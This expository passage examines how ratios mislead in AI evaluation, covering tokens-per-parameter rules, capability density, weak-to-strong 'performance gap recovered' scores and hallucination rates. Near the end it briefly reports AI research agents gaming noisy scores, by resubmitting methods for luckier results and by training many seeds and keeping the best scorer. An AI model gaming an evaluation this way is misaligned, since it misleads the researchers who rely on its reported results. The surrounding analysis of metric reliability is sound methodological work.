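Hallmann and Griebeler (2020), in *An identification of invariants in life history traits of amphibians and reptiles*, explain the two definitions. A trait can be invariant because its values cluster within a narrow range, or because it does not change systematically with body size. The second kind can still vary a great deal between species. The regression can detect only the second kind, because by the slope formula above, a slope of 1 means that c has no trend with m, however widely c varies. So the old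 regressions may be fair evidence of the second kind of invariance, and the reply is right that random ratios do not refute it. Nee and colleagues had themselves noted that a lack of systematic variation is very different from a lack of any variation. But Maynard Smith's "about 0.2" is a claim of the first kind, and their criticism of such claims still holds.

The objection about the null model matters less. If real ratios cluster more tightly than random ones, they may well be invariant in the first sense, but finding out requires looking at the ratios themselves, because a test that random numbers pass can't establish it. Choosing the null model is also awkward, as Nee and colleagues acknowledged. If they had drawn c from 0.5 to 0.9 instead of 0 to 1, the expected R² would have been 0.997.

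Later biologists tested for the two kinds separately. Hallmann and Griebeler look for a narrow range by comparing the spread of a trait with the spread of body size and checking whether the trait's values have a single peak. They look for a missing trend by regressing the trait on body size. Four amphibian traits, including incubation time and size at metamorphosis, passed both tests. In reptiles, only the number of clutches per year passed either test, and it passed only the one for a missing trend. A slope of 1 between two traits is still a criterion, but only as evidence that their ratio has no trend.

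### Products whose factors offset each other

Products can look constant for a different reason. The logarithm of a product XY is ln X + ln Y, and the variance of a sum includes the covariance of its parts:

$$\text{var}(\ln XY) = \text{var}(\ln X) + \text{var}(\ln Y) + 2\,\text{cov}(\ln X, \ln Y)$$

If X tends to be high when Y is low, the covariance of ln X and ln Y is negative, and ln XY varies less than it would if they were uncorrelated. When ln X and ln Y have equal variance and correlation r, the variance of ln XY is 2(1 + r) times the variance of either one. On a log scale, the product therefore varies less than either factor whenever r is below −0.5.

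If one part of a product was calculated by dividing by the other, the two parts automatically have a strong negative correlation. Suppose an evaluator runs five AI agents on the same tasks and records each agent's token use and bill per task. Dividing the bill by the tokens gives the cost per token.

| Agent | Tokens per task | Bill per task | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 50,000 | $2.10 | $42.00 |
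| W | 100,000 | $1.80 | $18.00 |
| X | 200,000 | $2.00 | $10.00 |
| Y | 400,000 | $2.20 | $5.50 |
| Z | 800,000 | $1.90 | $2.38 |

Tokens per task vary 16-fold and cost per token varies almost 18-fold, but their product stays between $1.80 and $2.20. In logarithms, the two variances are 0.961 and 0.966, and twice the covariance is −1.922, so the variance of the product is 0.005. Cost per token is the bill divided by tokens, so multiplying it by tokens gives back the bill. An evaluator could mistake this for evidence that agents with expensive tokens compensate by using fewer of them. Shuffling the five bills among the agents and recalculating cost per token would still give products between $1.80 and $2.20, even though the shuffle removes any link between bills and tokens.

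The bills are similar, perhaps because the evaluator stopped every agent at about $2. To find out whether agents compensate for high prices by using fewer tokens, the evaluator would need prices from another source, such as the providers' price lists. If multiplying those prices by the token counts also gave a roughly constant product, that would be a finding about the agents.

### Twenty training tokens per parameter

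Claims about AI models are vulnerable to both problems because model sizes, training data and computing budgets span many powers of ten. A well-known example is the rule that a language model should train on about 20 tokens for each of its parameters, or adjustable numbers. The rule goes back to *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, for which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models to find the best way to use a fixed amount of computing.

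Let N be the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the compute, counted in arithmetic operations. Training takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best N for each budget and fitted power laws in which N grows as C^a and D as C^b. Because ND is fixed at C/6, an estimate of N that is 10% too high makes D 9% too low and the ratio D/N 17% too low. The exponents a and b must also add up to 1, so D/N is proportional to C^(1−2a) and is constant only if a is exactly 0.5.

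"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" uses three methods to estimate a, the exponent relating optimal parameter count to compute, and gets 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. It concludes that parameters and training tokens should grow in "approximately equal proportions". The three estimates are close to each other compared with the earlier estimate of 0.73 by Jared Kaplan and colleagues. But dividing tokens by parameters in the paper's projections shows how much the small differences matter.

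| Parameters | Method 1 (a = 0.50) | Method 2 (a = 0.49) | Method 3 (a = 0.46) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 20 | 19 | 23 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 |
| 10 trillion | 22 | 29 | 143 |

By the third method, the best ratio rises sixfold from the top of the table to the bottom. The first column is steady because its projections come from a fitted power law with an exponent of 0.50, so it is not separate evidence that the ratio is constant. For the second method, the reported uncertainty in a (0.462 to 0.534) would allow the ratio to almost triple, or to fall by about 60%, over a millionfold increase in compute.

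A fitted exponent is the right kind of evidence for the claim that the best ratio has no trend, but it must be extremely precise to support extrapolation over many powers of ten. Hoffmann and colleagues also tested their prediction by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a test of exam-like questions. Gopher, which is four times as large and used the same compute with about one token per parameter, scored 60.0%. This confirmed that Gopher was too large for its compute budget, but a comparison at one budget can't show whether the best ratio is the same at other budgets.

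Later researchers have looked at the ratio itself. Most use the formula behind the third method, which predicts a model's loss (its error in predicting text) from N and D:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

At the best split of the budget, making the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller leaves the loss unchanged. This happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. If α and β are equal, the condition reduces to D/N = (B/A)^(1/α), which is the same for every budget; otherwise, the ratio changes with the budget. The 2022 estimates were 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β, which is why the third column of the table rises.

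Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, refitted this formula to the Chinchilla data with newer code and plotted the ratio of tokens to parameters against compute. The ratio stayed near 20, falling by 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute, depending on how they counted parameters. The original counts were ambiguous by up to 15%. When they deliberately multiplied every count by the same factor, the ratio moved up or down but stayed flat as compute increased. Adding the same number to every count made the ratio rise or fall with compute. An additive error like this could arise in practice if researchers disagree about whether to count the parameters that represent the vocabulary.

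Other training data give a different constant. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) plots the ratio with confidence intervals and reports no significant trend with compute, but the values are typically 10 to 12. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) argues that both exponents are 1/3, which makes the ratio constant at (B/A)³. Because B/A is cubed, overestimating it by 10% would raise the recommended ratio by 33%.

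In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence against a reliable constant. They found that increasing N and D together lowers the loss by more than the old formula allows, because it adds the two effects. Their own formula raises the sum of the N and D terms to a fitted power. Both fit very well, with an R² of 0.995 for the old formula and 0.998 for the new one on held-out runs from a grid of 404. But an excellent fit to the loss does not determine the best ratio. The ratios the two formulas predict diverge until they differ by a factor of 100 at the scale of the largest models, and the new formula's predictions are closer to the measurements.

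The rule can still be useful if the best ratio varies. *Unveiling Scaling Behaviors in Molecular Language Models* (2026), which covers models trained on text descriptions of molecules, reports that the best ratio falls steadily as compute grows. Yet *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025) found that training at 20 tokens per parameter kept similar models within 1% of the best loss over a more than 3,000-fold range of compute. These findings are compatible because loss changes very little near the best ratio. With the 2022 estimates and Gopher's compute budget, the formula predicts a loss of 1.931 for a model with 40 billion parameters trained at 60 tokens per parameter, and 1.938 for one with 70 billion parameters trained at 20. Differences this small also make the best ratio hard to measure.

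The ratio varies widely among actual models. GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter, and Llama 3 8B had about 1,900, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The rule minimises only the cost of training, but developers often train a small model for much longer because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

### Capability density

In other cases the supposed constant is a rate of growth. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Densing Law of LLMs* that the "capability density" of language models doubles about every three months. To calculate a model's density, they trained a family of small reference models and estimated how benchmark scores depend on size. They used this to estimate how many parameters a reference model would need to match the model's score, then divided by the model's actual parameter count. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with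 12 billion has a density of 3.

The objection to a slope of 1 does not apply here, because Xiao and colleagues calculated the ratio for each of 29 models and plotted it against release date. Density rose from below 0.1 for Llama 1 to about 3 for the best recent models in their study. The R² of 0.91 is less informative, because they fitted the line to the highest density reached so far, which can never fall. If density had nothing to do with date, 29 models would still set about four records on average, and a rising line would fit those records quite well. The growth rate also changed, with density on MMLU doubling about every 144 days before the release of ChatGPT and every 95 days after it.

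The numerator, effective size, is an estimate that magnifies small differences in loss. It is proportional to the size-dependent part of the loss raised to the power −1/α. If α were 0.34, as in the Chinchilla estimates, reducing that part of the loss by 10% would increase effective size by 36%. The reference models are also all trained on one trillion tokens, while the real models were trained on more over time, from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. Xiao and colleagues attribute much of the growth in density to more and better data. Part of the trend therefore comes from training on more tokens per parameter, which requires extra compute.

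The density trend also depends on what the benchmarks measure. It may well hold for reasoning and coding, but it does not extend to factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests factual knowledge in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The analysis enters the logarithm of size and the release date as separate variables instead of dividing by size. If density doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a given size would rise by about 1.3 percentage points per month. The observed rise was 0.13 points per month, which is indistinguishable from zero. Newer models did answer more questions correctly, but only because they tended to be larger.

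### Intelligence per watt

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) divides a model's accuracy by the average power that the hardware draws while running it. The paper compares the best model and hardware for local use in each of three years. It reports both the accuracy and the ratio, so dividing the accuracy by the ratio gives the power.

| Year | Accuracy | Power (watts) | Accuracy per watt |
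|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23.2% | 293 | 0.00079 |
| 2024 | 48.7% | 271 | 0.00180 |
| 2025 | 71.3% | 171 | 0.00418 |

The ratio grew at a nearly constant rate, 2.27-fold in the first year and 2.32-fold in the second, although its components did not improve steadily. Accuracy rose 2.10-fold in the first year and 1.46-fold in the second, while power fell by a factor of 1.08 and then 1.59. The faster drop in power happened to offset the slower gain in accuracy almost exactly. Measurement error makes the match look even more like luck, since the reported standard deviations put the second year's growth anywhere from about 1.9-fold to 2.7-fold.

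The total gain of 5.3-fold is real, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute 3.1-fold to models and 1.7-fold to hardware. They also report accuracy per joule, which divides accuracy by energy (power multiplied by time). That ratio grew 18-fold. Models again contributed 3.1-fold, but hardware contributed 5.9-fold because newer hardware is faster and also draws less power. Whether models or hardware contributed more therefore depends on the denominator. Power is the relevant denominator when the concern is a laptop overheating, and energy is when the concern is the electricity bill.

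Extrapolating the yearly rate would be risky because accuracy can't exceed 100%. From 71.3% it can grow at most 1.4-fold, so even a perfect model would have to use about 39% less power to extend the trend by a year.

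## Scores that report the fraction of a gap recovered

An accuracy of 70% can be excellent on one task and poor on another, and many other measurements have no natural scale at all. Evaluators often deal with this by choosing two reference points, a floor and a ceiling, and reporting how much of the distance between them a result covers:

$$S = \frac{R - F}{C - F}$$

The fraction of the gap recovered is (R − F) / (C − F), where R is the result, F is the floor and C is the ceiling. If random guessing scores 25% on a test and an expert scores 85%, a model that scores 70% has covered 45 of the 60 points, or 75% of the gap. The formula also works when lower is better, because both differences change sign.

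Only R describes the system under test; the evaluator chooses the floor and the ceiling, and both can distort the score. A floor that is far too low makes almost any result look excellent, and a floor too close to the ceiling makes the score noisy and can push it above 100%.

### A floor that is too low

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a language model's activations (the numbers the model computes while processing text) as combinations of a few features from a very large set. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a language.

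A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of a language model's activations loses some information. To find out how much this matters, researchers run the model with the reconstruction in place of the original activations and measure the model's loss in predicting text. They usually convert this loss to a score called loss recovered, where the ceiling is the loss of the unmodified model and the floor is the loss with the activations set to zero. An autoencoder that outputs only zeros scores 0%, and one that reconstructs its input perfectly scores 100% (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*).

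Researchers often study the residual stream, which carries the results of earlier layers to later ones, so setting its activations to zero erases everything the model has computed about the text so far. Suppose a model's loss is normally 2.0 and rises to 12 with zeros. That is worse than guessing at random among 50,000 tokens, which gives a loss of 10.8 (the natural logarithm of 50,000). Replacing the activations with their average might do less damage and give a loss of 5. The table scores two autoencoders against each floor.

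| Floor | Reconstruction with a loss of 2.2 | Reconstruction with a loss of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 98% | 95% |
| 5 | 93% | 83% |

The first autoencoder adds 0.2 to the loss and the second adds 0.5. In both rows, the second therefore falls short of 100% by two and a half times as much as the first, and the ranking stays the same. But someone who sees only 98% and 95% will probably conclude that both autoencoders are nearly perfect.

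In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) applied their largest autoencoder, with 16 million features, to GPT-4, and it scored 98.2% on this measure. Yet with the reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss was the same as that of a model trained with only 10% of its compute. Both figures can be true because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. In the scaling formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, cutting Gopher's compute tenfold raises the best achievable loss by only about 0.1, which is 1% of a gap of 10.

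Gao and colleagues consider the compute comparison more natural than loss recovered. It is also biased, because it turns small differences in loss into large differences in compute, much as capability density does with model size. The plain increase in loss avoids both biases, but few readers know whether an increase of 0.2 is large. Gao and colleagues still use a floor when they measure how accurately an autoencoder reproduces the activations themselves. They divide its error by the error of always predicting the average activation, which is a more demanding reference point than always predicting zero.

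*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), which compares more than 200 autoencoders, still defines loss recovered in the same way, with the zero floor. It calls the trade-off between this kind of accuracy and the number of active features necessary but not sufficient for judging an autoencoder, and adds seven other measures. Its software also reports the KL divergence, which measures how far the reconstruction shifts the model's predicted probabilities.

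A low floor can't change the ranking of autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model, because they share a floor and ceiling, but it can change the ranking when the floors differ. In an appendix, Karvonen and colleagues compare autoencoders for a trained model, Pythia-1B, with autoencoders for a copy whose weights are still random. Replacing the activations with zeros causes some KL divergence, and they score each autoencoder by the fraction of it that the reconstruction avoids. The autoencoders for the trained model score higher, even though their reconstructions cause more KL divergence, which is worse. Karvonen and colleagues expected this, because a random model makes essentially random predictions and leaves little to recover.

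Invented numbers show how the score can be higher for the model whose predictions the reconstruction disturbs more. If zeros cause a divergence of 8 in the trained model and the reconstruction causes 0.4, the score is 95%. If zeros cause a divergence of 0.1 in the random model and the reconstruction causes 0.02, the score is only 80%, although the reconstruction's divergence is a twentieth as large.

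### A gap that is too small

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced weak-to-strong training, in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The method trains a small model on correct answers and has it label new examples. It then trains a large model, the student, on those labels, mistakes included, and trains another copy of the large model on correct answers for comparison. The small model's performance is the floor, and the comparison copy's is the ceiling. The score, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the fraction of the gap between them that the student closes. It is 0 if the student only matches the small model and 1, or 100%, if it matches the copy trained on correct answers.

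With a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues also rewarded confident predictions during training.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, reported scores well over 100%. Their method keeps only the questions that the weak model answers consistently, trains the strong model on them, and uses the strong model to relabel some of the discarded questions. They tested it with two pairs of models on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K (1,319 questions) and a 500-question version of MATH. The standard errors in the table are based on these test sizes and assume that the errors in the three accuracies are independent.

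| Models and benchmark | Gap (points) | Accuracy, usual method → new | PGR, usual method → new | Standard error of new PGR (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, GSM8K | 5.6 | 75.2% → 81.5% | 7% → 121% | 31 |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 8.2 | 16.8% → 21.8% | 66% → 127% | 36 |
| Llama 3, MATH | 9.4 | 27.2% → 35.2% | 36% → 121% | 36 |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 27.3 | 62.4% → 72.9% | 51% → 90% | 6 |

The largest improvement in accuracy, 10.5 points for DeepSeek on GSM8K, produces the smallest improvement in PGR. Llama 3 gains 6.3 points on the same benchmark, but its PGR rises by 113 points because its gap is narrow. PGR exceeds 100% only for the three narrow gaps.

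With DeepSeek on MATH, the weak model scores 11.4%, the ceiling is 19.6% and the new method reaches 21.8%. In a test of 500 questions, that is 57, 98 and 109 correct answers. The gap between the weak model and the ceiling is 41 questions, so each question changes PGR by 2.4 points, and each percentage point of accuracy changes it by 12.

### The error of the score

Let e stand for the error in each measurement. For small errors, the error in the score is approximately

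$$e_S \approx \frac{e_R - S\,e_C - (1-S)\,e_F}{C-F}$$

Dividing by a small gap magnifies all three errors. The floor appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the original ratio, so its error partly cancels and has a weight of 1 − S. That error counts in full if the student does no better than the weak model and has no effect if the student matches the ceiling.

For example, the usual method scored 16.8%, a PGR of 66%. If the weak model's true accuracy were 9.4% instead of 11.4%, correcting only the top of the ratio would raise the score to 90%. Correcting the bottom as well brings it to 73%. (The shared floor also means that a plot of PGR against the weak model's accuracy has the same problem as a plot of gains against starting scores.)

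If the errors are independent, the standard error of the score is

$$\sigma_S \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + S^2\sigma_C^2 + (1-S)^2\sigma_F^2}}{C-F}$$

An accuracy p measured on n questions has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 1.8 points for both the result and the ceiling, and 1.4 points for the floor. These errors give the PGR of 127% a standard error of 36 points.

That is probably too pessimistic, because all three models answered the same questions and an unusually hard set would lower all their scores. If correct answers correlate at 0.5 between each pair of models, the standard error falls to about 25 points. The uncertainty is lopsided, because underestimating the gap raises the score more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Fieller's method, a standard way to calculate confidence intervals for ratios, accounts for this asymmetry and gives a 95% interval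 of 86% to 198%. None of these figures includes the variation from retraining the models with a different random seed.

PGR exceeds 100% exactly when the student beats the ceiling, so a simpler way to check such a score is to ignore the floor and compare the student's 109 correct answers with the ceiling's 98. With the same correlation of 0.5, the standard error of that difference is about 9 questions, so a lead of 11 could easily be luck. The lead over the usual method, 109 to 84, is much stronger evidence that the new method helps. However, 109 was the best result from 20 configurations, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be a lucky one.

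Shi and colleagues recognised that a small gap could make PGR unreliable and retested 13 of the DeepSeek configurations on 5,000 questions. Twelve of the 13 scores fell, including the 127%, which became 107%. The number of configurations above 100% dropped from seven to three. A different configuration now had the highest score, 111%, with an accuracy 1.2 points above the ceiling.

They attribute the lower scores to the weak model, whose accuracy (the floor) fell from 11.4% to 9.3%, and conclude that the 500-question test is reliable. But a lower floor can't explain most of the change, because it raises any PGR below 100%. One configuration had exactly matched the ceiling on 500 questions, so its PGR would have been 100% with any floor. It fell to 76% because the student's accuracy dropped from 19.6% to 17.6% while the ceiling rose from 19.6% to 20.1%.

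A student may sometimes really outperform the ceiling, because the ceiling in PGR is the performance of one model after one training procedure, and a better choice of questions could improve on it. Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as, intuitively, everything the strong model knows. A reliable score above 100% would show that the measured ceiling was below what the strong model knows.

### Comparing recovery across tasks

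The main argument for these scores is that they put different tasks on one scale. Suppose a method raises accuracy from 50% to 60% on one task and from 80% to 88% on another, and the ceiling is 90% on both. The first gain is larger in points, but it covers a quarter of the gap, while the second covers four-fifths. Burns and colleagues needed to compare results across 22 language datasets, chess puzzles and a task of predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Another of Karvonen and colleagues' scores measures how well removing certain features corrects a biased classifier. They say that dividing by the possible improvement allows fair comparison across classes and models, but their appendix warns that comparing this score between trained and random models may mislead because the baseline accuracies differ so much.

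The average score over tasks depends on how it is calculated. The mean of the four new PGR scores in the table above is 115%, but dividing the total improvement by the total gap gives 105%. The second calculation gives wide gaps more weight, so a lucky result on a narrow gap has less influence.

The comparison also depends on the floor representing a realistic alternative. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, report a second measure beside PGR because someone with enough correct answers to train the weak teacher could use them to train the strong model directly. Their outperforming ratio is the error of that directly trained model divided by the error of the weak-to-strong student. Suppose the errors are 10 for the teacher, 4 for the student, 2 for the ceiling and 3 for the directly trained model. The student has recovered 75% of the gap, but the outperforming ratio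 is 0.75, so training the strong model directly would have worked better. In some of their simulations, the student beat its teacher but lost to the directly trained model.

Floors also need to be measured under the same conditions as results. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) tests game-playing agents on levels they have not seen and measures random play's score on the same levels. One agent scored 5.1 times as much as random play when it sampled actions from its own probabilities, but less than random play when it always took its most probable action. On the game heist, the agents' results on new levels were indistinguishable from random play. The paper recommends reporting the random floor for both the training levels and the new ones.

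Researchers still use PGR. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the original definition, and *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a theoretical paper, adapts it to prediction error. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study of AI agents that search for ways to make small models safer, uses a related score with the untrained model's score as the floor and a perfect score as the ceiling. A perfect score has no sampling error and no method can exceed it, but it may be unattainable. The best methods closed 96% of the gap for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) and 26% for sycophancy, which could mean either that the sycophancy methods were worse or that those benchmarks were harder to score perfectly on. Because the methods' scores were still noisy, some agents resubmitted the same method in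 the hope of a luckier score, and the researchers excluded those runs.

In an experiment that Anthropic announced in April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents look for weak-to-strong methods that would raise PGR (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). On a dataset of chat preferences, two of the researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five. The researchers chose a pair of models with a substantial gap, which limits the noise in PGR. But the agents could submit predictions without limit, and in an extreme case one trained models with many random seeds, kept the best scorer and used it to train the next generation. Tests on other datasets are therefore more informative than the 0.97. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding in those tests, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

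Wen and colleagues also tried one of the agents' methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, and reported an improvement of 0.5 in ordinary points, which was too small to distinguish from noise. If the gap in that test had been two points, the same improvement would have been a PGR of 0.25, slightly above the human researchers' 0.23.

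## Rates whose denominator depends on the model

Unlike ordinary accuracy, a conditional rate covers only some of the cases, and each model's behaviour determines which ones. For example, accuracy on attempted questions leaves out every question the model declined, and some evaluators also leave out replies that their scoring software can't read. Two models compared on such a rate are therefore scored on different sets of cases, even though both took the same test.

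### Hallucination rates

One conditional rate that affects model rankings comes from a test of factual knowledge. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 questions to language models on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the right answer is 24.8, a reply of 25 is partially correct and a reply of 28 is incorrect. The hallucination rate is

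$$H = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

where *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of questions not attempted. Correct answers don't appear in the formula, but they determine how many questions are left for the denominator. Four imaginary models show the effect on a test of 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Hallucination rate | Right minus wrong |
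|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 20 | 30 | 50 | 37.5% | −10 |
| K | 50 | 30 | 20 | 60% | 20 |
| L | 60 | 15 | 25 | 37.5% | 45 |
| M | 95 | 5 | 0 | 100% | 90 |

J and K give the same number of wrong answers. K's rate is higher only because K correctly answers 30 questions on which J abstained, which removes them from the denominator. L gives half as many wrong answers as J but also abstains half as often, so their rates are the same. M gets five questions in a hundred wrong and has the worst possible rate because it never abstains.

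Accuracy is enough to undo the division. The denominator is the share of questions that the model did not get right, so

$$\text{share of all questions answered wrongly} = H \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$$

For K this gives 0.6 × 0.5, or 30%.

### What a model does when it doesn't know

Jackson and colleagues report the rate because it measures how likely a model is to give a wrong answer when it can't give the right one. By that standard, K really is worse than J, since K gives wrong answers to 30 of the 50 questions it can't answer correctly, and J to 30 of 80. The difference matters to someone building a system that passes hard questions to a search engine, because the system relies on the model to flag the questions it can't answer.

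The hallucination rate also has an advantage over the share of wrong answers, because it hardly depends on how many easy questions the test contains. Suppose the evaluator drops 20 questions that K answered correctly. K's wrong answers rise from 30% of the test to 37.5%, and right minus wrong falls from 20 to 0, but the hallucination rate is still 60%. Artificial Analysis (2026), the firm behind the test, made a similar change in October, when it released version 1.1 with new questions and without those that had become too easy. Most models' scores for right minus wrong fell as a result.

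However, the formula counts every correct answer as knowledge, including lucky guesses, and every wrong answer as a failure to admit ignorance. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated: 100% on 40 questions, 60% on another 50, and close to 0% on the last 10. If it answers whenever it is more likely right than wrong, it gets 70 right and 20 wrong, for a hallucination rate of 67% despite its perfect calibration. It could reduce the rate to 0% by abstaining on the 50 uncertain questions, but it would then lose 30 correct answers.

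Jackson and colleagues' main score, the Omniscience Index, treats this case differently. It subtracts wrong answers from right ones and divides by the total number of questions:

$$\text{OI} = 100 \times \frac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$$

Here *c* is the number of correct answers, and the denominator is the same for every model. The imaginary model scores 50 if it answers the uncertain questions and 40 if it abstains. In general, a model with probability *q* of being right gains *q* − (1 − *q*) on average by answering, which is positive when *q* is above one half. Evaluators can choose a different penalty for wrong answers. If it were 3 points instead of 1, answering would raise the average score only when *q* is above 75%, which may be closer to what a hospital wants.

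Jackson and colleagues point out that the index also has a weakness. A system that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested. They consider this case rare in practice, since every model attempted at least 42% of the questions, and all but one attempted at least 65%. On the hallucination rate, though, the same policy gets a perfect 0%. An earlier edition of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small presumably knows few of the answers, so it must have declined nearly every question.

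Artificial Analysis now counts both accuracy and the hallucination rate in its overall Intelligence Index. AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. A model that refused every question would therefore earn 5 of the 15 available points. A model with GPT-5's 2025 results (39% accuracy and an 81% hallucination rate) would earn slightly less, 4.9.

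### Published rates as shares of all questions

Any two of accuracy, hallucination rate and right minus wrong are enough to calculate the third and the share of all questions answered wrongly. The 2025 figures in the next table come from Jackson and colleagues, except those for Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 13 on the index and was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The 2026 figures come from Artificial Analysis' results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, except the hallucination rate of Claude Opus 5.5, which comes from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Because the published figures are rounded, the calculated ones can be off by a point or two, and the calculated rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 by about four points.

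| Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *2025 questions* | | | | |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | 49% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 85% | 40% | 13 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 0 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | −6 |
| *2026 questions* | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 69% | 22% | 46 |
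| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 17% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 11% | 5% | 54 |

Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 are real counterparts of models K and J. They gave wrong answers to almost the same share of questions, but Gemini's hallucination rate was about 20 percentage points higher because it answered more questions correctly.

GPT-5's hallucination rate was about three times that of Claude 4.5 Haiku, while its share of wrong answers was 2.3 times as large. The difference disappears with a third denominator, which counts only the replies that were fully right or fully wrong: GPT-5 was wrong 56% of the time and Haiku 58%. Haiku did better on the first two measures because it answered less often, and its answers were no more likely to be right. Jackson and colleagues call Haiku more reliable than models of similar accuracy, such as gpt-oss-120b. That comparison is sound because models with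 similar accuracy have similar denominators.

Among the 2026 models, Gemini 4 Carbon has by far the lowest hallucination rate of the three, and here the components are consistent with that. Carbon is wrong on about 5% of all questions and Claude Fable 5.1 on about 22%. But in every hundred questions, Fable also gets about 9 more right than Carbon, along with about 17 more wrong. Fable is therefore the better choice if a wrong answer does less than roughly half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon is better if it does more. The hallucination rates alone, 11% for Carbon and 69% for Fable, are not enough to work this out.

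*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest effort setting, gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not answer correctly. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol had a rate of 55%. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than Astra. If Astra was at least as accurate as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 65%, it answered no more than about 21% of all questions wrongly, and at least three-quarters of its definite answers were right despite the 59% rate.

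As models improve, the hallucination rate is also computed from fewer questions. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, and Fable 5.1 failed to answer about 960 of them correctly. For a model with 95% accuracy, that number would be only 150, and a hallucination rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

### Different questions, not just fewer

The denominators also contain different kinds of questions. GPT-5 failed to answer about 3,660 of the 6,000 questions correctly in 2025, and Haiku about 5,040, so at least 1,380 questions count towards Haiku's rate but not GPT-5's. The questions a strong model fails to answer correctly are probably harder than average. Gaps in knowledge may be harder for a model to detect on these questions, or may be easier if the topic is obviously obscure.

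An evaluator who has the results for each question can avoid this by calculating both rates on the questions that neither model answered correctly. J and K would then have the same denominator, and any difference between their rates would come from how often each one guesses. However, every pair of models needs its own set of questions, so the method suits a comparison of two models better than a leaderboard of forty.

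*MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of rate to compare systems that store details from a patient's past conversations for an AI health assistant. The paper argues that such a system must know when to abstain. It counts abstentions as incorrect responses, and measures hallucination as the share of incorrect responses that are confident wrong answers instead. ReMem has the lowest rate, 60%, and Letta has 80%, which makes ReMem look much safer.

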